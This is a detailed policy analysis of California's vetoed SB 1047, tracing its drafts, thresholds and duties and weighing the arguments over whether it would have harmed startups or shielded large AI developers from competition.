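# California's SB 1047 and startups: would the bill have protected large AI developers from competition?

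## What SB 1047 required and of whom

The California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test whether those models could cause mass casualties or comparable damage, to publish their safety procedures and to hire outside auditors. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, presented it as a law for a handful of very large companies. Many startups, along with investors and advocacy groups that work with them, opposed it, arguing that it would burden young firms and weaken competition.

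### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that help develop and promote it. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern were coauthors by the time of the Assembly vote, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 on May 21, according to the action log in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

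The Assembly then rewrote much of the bill. Wiener's amendments of June 5 added a minimum cost of $100 million to a test that had been based on computing power, as the newsletter Transformer had reported in advance in *Wiener*. They also narrowed the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, because supporters of open models feared that only closed models could comply, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains.

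A second set of June amendments came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Until then, a developer could avoid most duties by certifying that its model had no hazardous capabilities, but it had to do so before training, when there was no model to examine. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. The committee removed the exemption, required outside audits and let a state body revise the computing thresholds starting in 2027.

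The bill changed again in August, when it cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee, as Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported. The amendments dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones. Under the amendments, fine-tuning a model for less than $10 million would create no duties. The final text required developers to take "reasonable care", where the June text had required "reasonable assurance", and it moved the start of the audits from 2028 to 2026.

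The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16 (Wiener's office announced 49 to 15 that day), and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on August 29 by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly that the bill selected models by size and cost rather than by the risks of their actual use. He then convened an expert working group, and Wiener later introduced SB 53, which his office described as codifying developers' voluntary safety commitments.

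### Training, fine-tuning and open weights

The kind of AI model SB 1047 addressed consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. These numbers are set by training, in which a computer repeatedly runs the model on large amounts of data, measures the error in its outputs and adjusts the weights slightly.

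The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, called floating-point operations (FLOP). SB 1047's main threshold was 10^26 FLOP. The bill also defined a large "computing cluster" as one with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so the run would take longer.

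Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on additional data, to adapt it to some purpose. A hospital supplier, for example, might fine-tune a general model on medical records. Fine-tuning is usually far cheaper than the original training and can use far less data. The Assembly committee cited leaked specifications, which it warned might not be reliable, that put the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It compared this with OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples. The committee estimated those examples at roughly 200,000 tokens, which would make GPT-4's training data some 65 million times larger.

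A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access, or it can publish the weights. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, though most participants in the 2024 debate used the term "open source". Anyone can download such a model, run it, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards, and the company that trained it has no practical way to recall the copies. The committee noted that outside experts can inspect an open model, but also that people with bad intentions can alter it.

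### Which models the bill covered

Nearly all the duties depended on the term "covered model". In the enrolled text, meaning the final version that went to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gave two ways for a model to qualify before 2027:

- a developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, and that computing cost more than $100 million; or
- a developer made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, and that computing cost more than $10 million.

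A model was covered only if it met both parts of a test. The dollar figures included only the cost of computing, at average cloud prices when training began, so salaries and data purchases did not count. Developers estimated this cost themselves, and their estimates had to be reasonable.

Because a model had to meet both the computing and cost thresholds to be covered, the effective threshold would have changed with the price of computing. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. Fine-tuning with 3×10^25 operations then costs $30 million, and the operation threshold is harder for a fine-tuner to meet than the cost threshold. If prices later fall by two thirds, a developer can run 10^26 operations for about $33 million and stay outside the law. It would have to run more than 3×10^26 operations to exceed the $100 million threshold.

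From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to update the two operation counts every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. It could not change the dollar floors, which would rise only with inflation. The Biden administration's executive order on AI had already used the 10^26 figure, as the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024). In June 2024, the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of that computing. In August, the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, stated in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that no available model reached the threshold.

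A second term, "covered model derivative", included copies of a covered model that were unmodified, modified without fine-tuning, combined with other software, or fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations. The fine-tuning clause oddly repeats the words about a cost above $10 million, so on a literal reading a copy fine-tuned for less was neither a covered model nor, by virtue of its fine-tuning, a derivative. Safe Secure AI, the campaign for the bill, described the intended effect more simply in its *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which states that a person who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model was not a "developer" and had no obligations.

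The bill's duties fell on the "developer", meaning the person or company that did the initial training of a covered model or fine-tuned one past the second threshold. The definition did not depend on a company's revenue, headcount or age, so a two-year-old company and a trillion-dollar one had the same duties if they trained the same model.

### Duties and penalties

The bill's duties were meant to prevent "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a model that acted with limited human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not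 count.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and every copy under its own control, but not copies on other people's machines. It had to write a safety and security protocol that set out the tests for critical harm, the treatment of later modifications such as fine-tuning, and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for a third party to check compliance. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for the protocol and publish a redacted copy.

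Before releasing the model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Other obligations lasted as long as the model stayed in use. From January 1, 2026, the developer had to have an independent auditor examine its compliance every year, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign an annual statement to the attorney general. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights. It could not stop employees from giving the state evidence of violations or unreasonable risk, or punish them for doing so. It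 also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. These whistleblower rules also applied to the developer's contractors and subcontractors, some of which could be small firms.

SB 1047 set separate, lighter duties for operators of large computing clusters. It required them to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model and to ask whether the customer planned to train one.

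The state attorney general was the main enforcer and could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The main penalty against a developer was available only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. It was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Those caps would be about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the $100 million threshold, and $100 million and $300 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing. A paperwork failure that endangered nobody could still lead to a court order, but not to a penalty on that scale. Breaches of the whistleblower rules that would also violate the state's Labor Code carried a separate civil penalty, set by that code, whether or not anyone was harmed.

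Two of the bill's liability provisions are relevant to smaller firms. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its protocol with those of developers of "comparably powerful models", so a newcomer would have been judged partly against the practice of the leading laboratories. The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the act to someone else in exchange for access to its products. A company that trained a model therefore could not have required startups building on it to take over that liability.

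The bill also called for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power, including for startups. That provision would take effect only if the legislature funded it.

### Four kinds of startup

Both camps used "startups" to refer to at least four kinds of firm without distinguishing between them, though the bill's definitions apply differently to each.

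- Application startups build products on models that other companies have trained. They do no training of their own, so neither threshold applied to them directly. A product that combined a covered model with other software did count as a derivative, but the duties stayed with the developer of the underlying model.
- Firms that fine-tune adapt an existing model, often an open-weight one. They became developers only above 3×10^25 operations and $10 million.
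- Small firms that train their own models work at modest scale or in a narrow field. For them the relevant line was 10^26 operations and $100 million.
- Frontier challengers are young but heavily funded, and train large models to compete with the biggest laboratories. They were the startups most likely to cross that line.

The meaning of "startups" shifted even within a single document. In a February release, Wiener's office wrote that the duties did not apply to "startups developing less potent models", which implies that they could apply to startups developing potent ones. Later in the release, it wrote that the bill created no new obligations for startups at all. "We're not looking to cover startups," Wiener said before the June amendments, according to Transformer. The Assembly committee was referring to startups that would challenge the large developers when it denied that the bill would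 create "exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models".

ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that more than 140 companies backed an opposition letter from Y Combinator, which invests in very young firms. Some of these companies worked in healthcare and finance. Engine (2024), an advocacy group for startups, wrote to Wiener that startups use, develop and deploy AI, which covers all four kinds. A statement about "startups" could therefore be true of an application firm but false of a frontier challenger.

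Four disagreements remain once the term is defined. The first is over coverage. According to Local News Matters's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), supporters said the bill did not cover the vast majority of startups, and opponents replied that it would still have a chilling effect on small businesses. The second is over whether upstream developers, facing these duties, would have kept publishing the open models that many startups use. Y Combinator's letter raised that fear and also charged that the bill would "undermine competition", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024). The third is over whether the cost of protocols, audits and legal advice would have burdened a young firm more than a large one training a similar model. The fourth is over who stood to gain, and in particular whether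 the bill served the large developers it was written to regulate.

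## The case that the bill would harm startups

Most of the arguments that SB 1047 would harm startups appeared between the Senate vote in May 2024 and the Assembly vote in late August. The bill's wording changed several times in those months, so some complaints applied to one draft but not the next.

### The opponents and the drafts they read

The best-known protest from startups was the letter that Y Combinator organized and founders signed in June. Gardiner and Korte (2024) reported in Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* that it went to the chairs of the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. About half of the companies Y Combinator supported worked on AI. Earlier that month, Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, wrote in *Why YC went to DC* (2024) that he wanted to be the voice of "little tech" in Washington.

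The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used the same slogan. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, the firm's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), argued that established companies use politics to obtain rules that newcomers cannot meet, but they did not mention SB 1047. Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, applied the idea to the bill in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. The firm's chief legal officer then sent Wiener a long letter, in which Andreessen Horowitz (2024) stated that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers.

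Two prominent computer scientists joined them. Andrew Ng published two essays, *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) and *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), through DeepLearning.AI, the education company he founded. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, writing in the business magazine Fortune, predicted that the bill would harm universities and the public sector as well as small companies (*‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, 2024). Her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Lovely objected in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that Fortune had not told readers about the company or its backing from Andreessen Horowitz.

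The opposition that most influenced Democrats came from Congress. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7. On August 15, she and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again four days later, after the Assembly Appropriations Committee had amended the bill.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) gives the date of each draft, so readers can match most of these documents to the version that was current when they were written.

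| Document | Date | Draft it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Ng's first essay | After the May Senate vote | A draft built on "hazardous capability", a term that "critical harm" later replaced |
| Midha's interview | June 19 | June 5 |
| Y Combinator's letter | June 21 | Probably June 5; a new draft came out on June 20 |
| Ng's second essay | Summer, undated | A draft with the $100 million floor and the perjury clause |
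| Andreessen Horowitz's letter | August 2 | July 3 |
| Li's article | August 6 | July 3 |
| Lofgren's letter | August 7 | July 3 |
| Letter from eight members of Congress | August 15 | July 3 |
| Lofgren and Eshoo's letter | August 19 | The draft with the August committee amendments |

Critics of the investors emphasized their financial interests. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, pointed to nearly $50 million that Andreessen Horowitz had put into political committees. This spending helps to explain why the firm argued as it did, but it does not show that the firm was wrong. Anyone can check the firm's claims about the bill's text by reading the bill. Its financial interest matters more for claims that readers cannot check, such as its assertion that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" spend more than $100 million on training. The firm may have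 known this from its own investments, but it had a reason to exaggerate and named no startup.

### How the bill could have hurt a startup

Opponents often combined several ways the bill could harm startups into one argument. Within a few sentences, Midha went from unclear accounting rules to startups leaving the country, the end of open research and "regulatory capture". These predictions rest on different premises, and some could come true even if others did not.

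Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill covered startups from the outset, writing that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the bill would cover a startup only if it spent more than $100 million on computing for a single model, and startups also spend investors' money on staff, data and other models. The claim is plausible for startups trying to compete with the developers of the most advanced models, but for hardly any others.

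Andreessen Horowitz based its argument that the bill would harm smaller firms on the rules about modified models. The July draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and its definition of a "covered model derivative" contained no threshold at all, so the firm concluded that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. That follows only if making a derivative gave a company the duties of a developer. Under the enrolled text it did not, and the August amendments added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Li complained that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" cannot foresee every use of their models, but they would have had those duties only if they had trained or heavily fine-tuned a covered model.

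A startup that the bill didn't cover in 2024 might have been covered later. Andreessen Horowitz noted that the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. It counted at least three models trained with more than 3×10^25 operations, up from none sixteen months earlier. The count is misleading because that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, while a model trained from scratch had to exceed 10^26 operations. Midha argued that more efficient training would widen the bill's coverage, but a model that needs fewer operations is less likely to reach a fixed threshold.

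The worry makes more sense as a concern about funding. A young company's training budget grows if it succeeds, so investors may value it less today because of duties they expect it to face in five years. Li made a similar point about universities, which fell below the threshold only because they lacked funds. Ng feared that the new regulator would lower the fine-tuning threshold until small teams needed auditors. The draft he read allowed this, but the $10 million floor added later, which the state could not lower, removed most of the danger.

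Lofgren's main argument would apply even if the bill covered no startups. Small companies have advanced models, she wrote, because bigger companies release them, and a developer that could be liable for other people's misuse would stop releasing them. Raising the threshold does not address this concern. The argument depends on whether the bill would have led a large developer to withhold a model, and on whether startups could have found a comparable one elsewhere.

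Lofgren and Li also objected to the shutdown requirement, which they called a "kill switch". Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) had already replied that the requirement did not extend to copies outside the developer's control. That answers the objection for startups that run open models on their own machines, but not for those that rent access to closed models. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the attorney general could ask a court to shut such a model down, and the developer's customers would then lose it without warning. These startups already run the risk that a developer will withdraw its model for commercial reasons, and the bill would have added to that risk.

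Several opponents thought the bill's vague wording would do harm before anyone enforced the law. In his first essay, Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that no manufacturer can guarantee its motors won't end up in bombs. In his second, he objected that the draft required developers to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might cause and to adopt "appropriate" protections, though leading researchers disagreed about both. A developer who took sensible precautions now could not know what a jury would consider reasonable years later. Lofgren added that the science of testing models was not mature enough to support legal duties.

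Gandhi, writing in *Setting the Record Straight* for Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, answered that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had published guidance in July 2024. He added that many of the top laboratories had already promised the White House to test their models. That promise is good evidence that large laboratories could cope, but weaker evidence that a young company training its first very large model could, because it would have to set up a testing program while the standards were still unsettled.

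Vague wording would matter to a firm below the thresholds only if the firm could not tell that it was below them. Y Combinator's founders argued that courts might apply the bill to search engines or other ordinary software. Wiener conceded that the language could be improved but pointed out that ordinary software does not take 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. His argument was stronger, because a founder who read the thresholds could have ruled out being covered in most cases with a rough estimate of computing costs.

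Wiener was less careful about liability. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed, but the draft at the time allowed earlier suits. The August amendments later narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Wiener was right that injured people can already sue a developer of any size under ordinary negligence law. Andreessen Horowitz replied that software contracts usually block such claims for purely economic loss, but the victims of an attack would not have signed a contract with the developer.

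Finally, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers", while startups must hire expensive outside counsel. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, agreed that companies the size of Google could set up compliance systems far more easily than startups could. Midha called the bill a "regressive tax". This argument depends on the bill covering startups, either at first or later, because a law that covered only large companies would have imposed compliance costs on them and not on their smaller rivals.

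Lofgren and Eshoo offered a version of the argument without that weakness. They wrote that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulator to protect their own position. This would require a regulator with real discretion and large companies that saw an advantage in influencing how it was used. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Google and Meta were both writing to lawmakers against the bill at the time.

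### Could founders have gone to jail?

Y Combinator's founders wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", in a passage Silicon Republic quoted. The charge had a basis in the June 5 draft, which LegiPlex reproduces. Developers of covered models had to certify every year, under penalty of perjury and with a senior officer's signature, that they were complying with the act. A later draft, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, kept the certification, which had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

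Wiener replied that perjury requires a person to knowingly make a false statement, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction would not count. Andreessen Horowitz disputed much of his letter but described nearly the same test, under which the person must act willfully and know the relevant facts. A founder who merely failed to foresee a misuse would not meet that test, so the founders' sentence was wrong. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, called it "flatly untrue". The sentence also exaggerated who was at risk, since only officers who signed for the developer of a covered model were exposed, and no model available that summer was large enough to be covered.

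In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that perjury carries up to four years in prison and compared the bill to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. The comparison would fit only if Ford's executives had sworn to something about the car that they knew was false.

Opponents had a better argument about how the clause would affect honest people. Officers would have had to swear to estimates in a field where experts disagree. Andreessen Horowitz expected lawyers to advise them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certifications less informative. Ng expected some developers to hire advisers as proof of good faith and others to hold back their most advanced products. Both effects could occur without any convictions. If an internal test had shown signs of a danger that the certification omitted, a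 prosecutor could allege that the officer knew about it, and even a failed investigation would be costly for a small company.

Wiener overstated his side too. He told Politico that the bill would not send anyone to prison, but an officer who deliberately lied could have gone to prison. The Senate Appropriations Committee evidently did not rule out convictions. It estimated that the wider scope of felony perjury could cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in incarceration, as quoted by From the New World, a publication hostile to the bill.

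The August amendments removed the criminal penalty, so the claim that developers could be jailed no longer had any basis in the bill. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the bill's successor, that bill exempts false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

### Would startups have left California?

Y Combinator's founders also wrote that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burden, which would create "a massive incentive" to move innovation elsewhere. Midha predicted that most startups would have to relocate. They would have reason to do so only if leaving put them beyond the law's reach and cost less than complying.

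Wiener wrote that developers could not escape the bill by leaving California, because it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters, as the state's privacy laws do. Gandhi added that a company could avoid the bill only by giving up business in the world's fifth-largest economy. Andreessen Horowitz answered that nothing in the bill made coverage depend on doing business in California or dealing with Californians, and that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders.

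The firm had a point about the wording, since the enrolled text also defined a developer by who trained the model and did not mention location. Even so, moving to Texas would not necessarily have let a company escape the bill. The presumption protects only conduct outside the state, and a company that offers a model to Californians is acting at least partly inside it, so the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would probably have applied. The duties that came before training, such as securing the model against theft, would have been harder to impose on a data center in another state. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court had to decide whether it reached companies outside California, though both the founders and Wiener wrote as if the answer were obvious.

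Andreessen Horowitz argued in the same letter that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. That objection is strongest if the bill would have applied to companies in other states, in which case leaving California would have achieved little.

A startup below the bill's thresholds would have had no compliance costs, so any reason to leave California would have been indirect. It might have expected the law to cover it later, or it might have followed the laboratories whose engineers and models it relied on. Andreessen Horowitz argued that California was already becoming less competitive in technology. It cited the state's ninth place in new technology businesses in 2023, the technology jobs that San Francisco and San Jose lost between 2022 and 2023, and the decisions by Apple, HP and Tesla to move their headquarters or build major facilities elsewhere. All of this happened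 before Wiener introduced the bill, and for many reasons, so it is weak evidence of what a testing requirement would do.

Wiener's evidence was no stronger. He observed that California had kept growing after it passed strict privacy laws, but nobody knows how fast it would have grown without them. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies Silicon Valley, as saying that reasonable regulation with a small compliance burden would not drive the industry away. Her view depends on the burden being small, which the bill's opponents denied.

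Lofgren raised another possibility, that companies would stay in business but not release their models in California. She cited Meta's decision not to release an advanced model in Europe, and Andreessen Horowitz added that Apple had held back AI features there. For startups that build on other companies' models, losing access to those models could be a more serious threat than companies moving out of the state. But Lofgren and Eshoo, arguing that the bill could not keep dangerous models from criminals, also observed that a model published in another state would reach California through the internet. A California startup could have downloaded the same model, though perhaps without a license to use it commercially.

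## The case that the bill spared startups and could help them

Supporters of SB 1047 usually argued that it would leave startups alone. Some also argued that startups would benefit, because they would build on better-tested models and could one day use a public computing cluster. For its first six months, the bill also contained pricing rules that might have helped smaller customers of the large AI and cloud companies.

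### The argument from the threshold

Wiener gave the fullest version of the defense in his July 1 letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. He wrote that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and so to "only large labs, not startups". The bill would not require a license to train or release a model, and it did not ban any model because of its size. He explained that he had added the $100 million threshold to avoid covering startups by accident. Y Combinator had been among the first organizations he consulted in 2023, and he was still waiting for its detailed suggestions.

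The bill's sponsors and the founders who backed it reasoned in much the same way:

1. The main duties apply only to developers of very expensive models.
2. A company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model can afford to test it.
3. Every other company has no new duties.
4. The burden therefore falls on large, established developers.

The claim about who had the main duties was accurate by August, apart from the separate rule for companies that spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. It was less accurate in February. The bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no dollar floor and also covered cheaper models that performed as well as the largest ones. But even that draft excluded "an application developer using sourced models" from its definition of "developer", so application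 startups were outside the main duties from the beginning.

Supporters had some evidence that companies training covered models could afford the testing. Wiener pointed out in his letter to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that the largest developers had repeated their White House testing promises at an international summit in Seoul. Anthropic (2024), one of the laboratories the bill was likely to cover, called its safety policy "a reasonable burden" for companies with the resources to train a covered model. It also listed a comparable policy that Magic, a startup that builds AI models for programmers, had adopted voluntarily.

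Writing a policy costs less than paying for outside audits every year, though, and staff time may be scarcer than money. Anthropic reported that its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting its policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Losing that much senior staff time would hurt a company with forty employees more than one with a thousand. The smaller company might also have raised its $100 million for computing and have little left over. Supporters showed that anyone who could train a covered model could probably afford the testing, but not that the burden would be equal for all of them.

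The statement that every other company had no new duties was nearly right, but supporters seldom mentioned the few exceptions. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check their customers, even if the operators had never trained a model. Under the enrolled text, they risked penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. A young cloud company could have had these duties, although few would have owned a cluster that large. The whistleblower rules also applied to contractors. The July 3 draft required contractors to run their own anonymous complaint systems, which Anthropic warned could apply to anyone from data labelers to food vendors. The final bill made the developer responsible for this instead.

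Startups might also have faced new contract terms. The February draft would have required developers of covered models to impose "reasonable requirements" on companies that built on them. Legislators later removed that provision, but developers still had to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models did not cause critical harm, and an obvious way to do so was to restrict what customers could do. The bill banned shifting liability to customers, but it did not stop developers from restricting use. A ban on weapons work would not have affected a startup that makes sales software, but one that tests computer networks for weaknesses or designs proteins might have lost model capabilities it needed.

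The weakest part of the argument is the conclusion that the burden would fall on established companies, which assumes that any company with a large training budget is established. In his reply to Lofgren, Wiener wrote that the bill "does not apply to startups or smaller companies". He was accurate in the next sentence, where he wrote that the threshold excluded "the vast majority of AI developers". Gandhi described the companies affected as "billion- and trillion-dollar companies", but investors sometimes value a startup at a billion dollars within a year or two of its founding, so his description includes the frontier challengers that opponents were worried about. Established developers could also have passed part of their costs on to customers, many of which are startups, by raising prices.

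### Which objections the exemption answers

Wiener used the threshold to answer several complaints. His reply about liability, for instance, is a good answer for companies below the threshold, because the bill would not have changed their legal exposure. But the exemption does little to answer other objections, which concerned companies above the threshold or what those companies would do to their customers.

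| Objection | Does the exemption answer it? |
|---|---|
| Application startups would have to pay for safety tests and audits | Yes. They would have had neither duty |
| Founders who adapt an open model would become responsible for its safety | Yes, after the August amendments, if they spent $10 million or less on computing |
| Small firms that train their own models would have to leave California to avoid the cost of complying | Yes, as long as they stayed below the thresholds |
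| Investors would avoid startups that might grow into the law | Partly. The state could not lower the dollar floors, but a successful company could outgrow them |
| Frontier challengers would struggle with the duties | No. The bill would have applied to them |
| Large developers would stop releasing models that startups use | No. This depends on how covered companies respond |
| A court could shut down a model that startups rent | No. The startup would lose access even though it had no duties itself |

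The remaining objections are narrower than the claim that the bill would regulate startups in general. They are also harder to settle by reading the bill, because they depend on how developers, investors and courts would have behaved.

### Safer models as a benefit to startups

Simon Last co-founded Notion, a San Francisco company whose productivity software runs on AI models. On August 16, he wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders that Notion would face no new burdens and was "not concerned about indirect effects" from regulation of the companies it worked with. He expected startups to be better off.

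Last argues first that a model's developer can test it better than a company that builds applications on it. An application company usually sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The developer has the weights, knows how it trained the model and employs people who understand it. If the developer does the testing, thousands of customers don't each have to repeat it with less information. Last wrote that it would be "unrealistic and crippling" to make application developers solely responsible for the safety of systems they had not built. In opposing articles in the Los Angeles Times, Last and Lekas (2024) debated whether such testing was feasible. Last compared it to the safety testing of cars, aircraft and prescription drugs.

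He also argued that startups share a reputation, so if one AI product contributed to a catastrophe, customers might lose trust in all AI products, and lawmakers might respond with hasty and much harsher rules. Wiener gave a similar warning in July, saying that the industry could lose its freedom to experiment if public trust collapsed. A small company has an interest in preventing this but can't do it alone, because it has no say in how carefully a large laboratory tests its models.

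However, the benefit to startups would have been smaller than Last suggested. The bill required developers to test only for catastrophic harms, not for the inaccurate summaries or leaked documents that are much more likely to harm Notion's customers. A startup could have read developers' redacted safety protocols and audit reports before choosing a supplier, but it would have learned about the risk of catastrophe and little about whether the model was good enough for its product.

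Startups would also have had to wait for the benefit, because no released model had yet passed the computing threshold. Last thought the next generation very likely would. The bill would have given no new assurance to a startup using an older or smaller model.

This argument is in some tension with the claim that testing would be cheap. Supporters said that large developers already did most of what the bill required, so complying would cost them little. But if developers were already doing the testing, the bill would have made startups' suppliers only slightly safer. Wiener responded that voluntary commitments can change when a company gets new leaders or faces stronger competition. On that view, the bill would have protected startups against their suppliers becoming careless later. That is a reasonable benefit to claim, but it is hard to measure and would have depended on the state enforcing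 the law.

Paul Lekas, who handled public policy for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, expected startups' customers to lose out. He argued that developers would have to anticipate "every possible way" people might misuse their models, and that Californians would lose access to useful AI tools as a result. He exaggerated the duty, since the bill covered only unreasonable risks of critical harm. His better objection, which Lofgren shared, was that testing standards were not ready. If nobody yet knew how to test reliably for these dangers, an audited test would have given a startup less assurance than a crash test gives a car buyer.

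Startups also benefit from having several model suppliers. In an April letter opposing the bill, Chamber of Progress (2024) argued that competition among model developers leads to more innovation in applications, at lower cost. If testing duties had discouraged even one or two developers from releasing models, the remaining suppliers could have charged more, and startups might have been worse off despite the added safety. Last saw no such danger for Notion. But Notion had more than 100 million users and could probably negotiate with its suppliers, so Last's view is limited evidence about a company with ten employees and no bargaining power.

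### The rules on prices and access

The provision that would have intervened most directly in the market was section 22605 of the February draft. It had two parts:

- A developer that sold access to a covered model had to publish a "transparent, uniform" price schedule and could not engage in "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" when it set prices or granted access.
- A company that operated a large computing cluster had to do the same for computing power.

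A public price list would probably have helped small buyers. Some cloud companies also develop AI models or invest in laboratories that do, and they could charge a startup more than they charge a partner, or make the startup wait longer for scarce chips. With the list, the startup would at least have known what others paid.

The rule had large gaps. Prices had to be uniform only "at a given level of quality and quantity", so a cloud company could still have offered lower rates to customers that bought in bulk, which are mostly large companies. The ban on "unlawful discrimination" covered conduct that was already illegal, and the draft did not define "noncompetitive activity". Publishing prices can also weaken competition when a market has few sellers, because each can see what the others charge and match it.

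The pricing rule might also have hurt some of the startups it seemed designed to help. By the time the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered the bill in April, it included an exception that let cluster operators give free or discounted access to public bodies and academic institutions, or for noncommercial research, but the exception didn't mention startups. Cloud companies commonly give young firms free computing credits to win them as customers, and a court could have concluded that the rule prohibited this. The exception also didn't cover developers who wanted to offer cheaper access to their models.

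The July 3 draft still contained the section and allowed the attorney general to sue over violations. On a literal reading, a developer that charged unequal prices could have faced the same civil penalties as one that neglected its safety duties. On July 23, Anthropic asked the Assembly Appropriations Committee to delete the section, arguing that it had nothing to do with preventing catastrophes and might have unintended consequences in the markets for AI and cloud computing.

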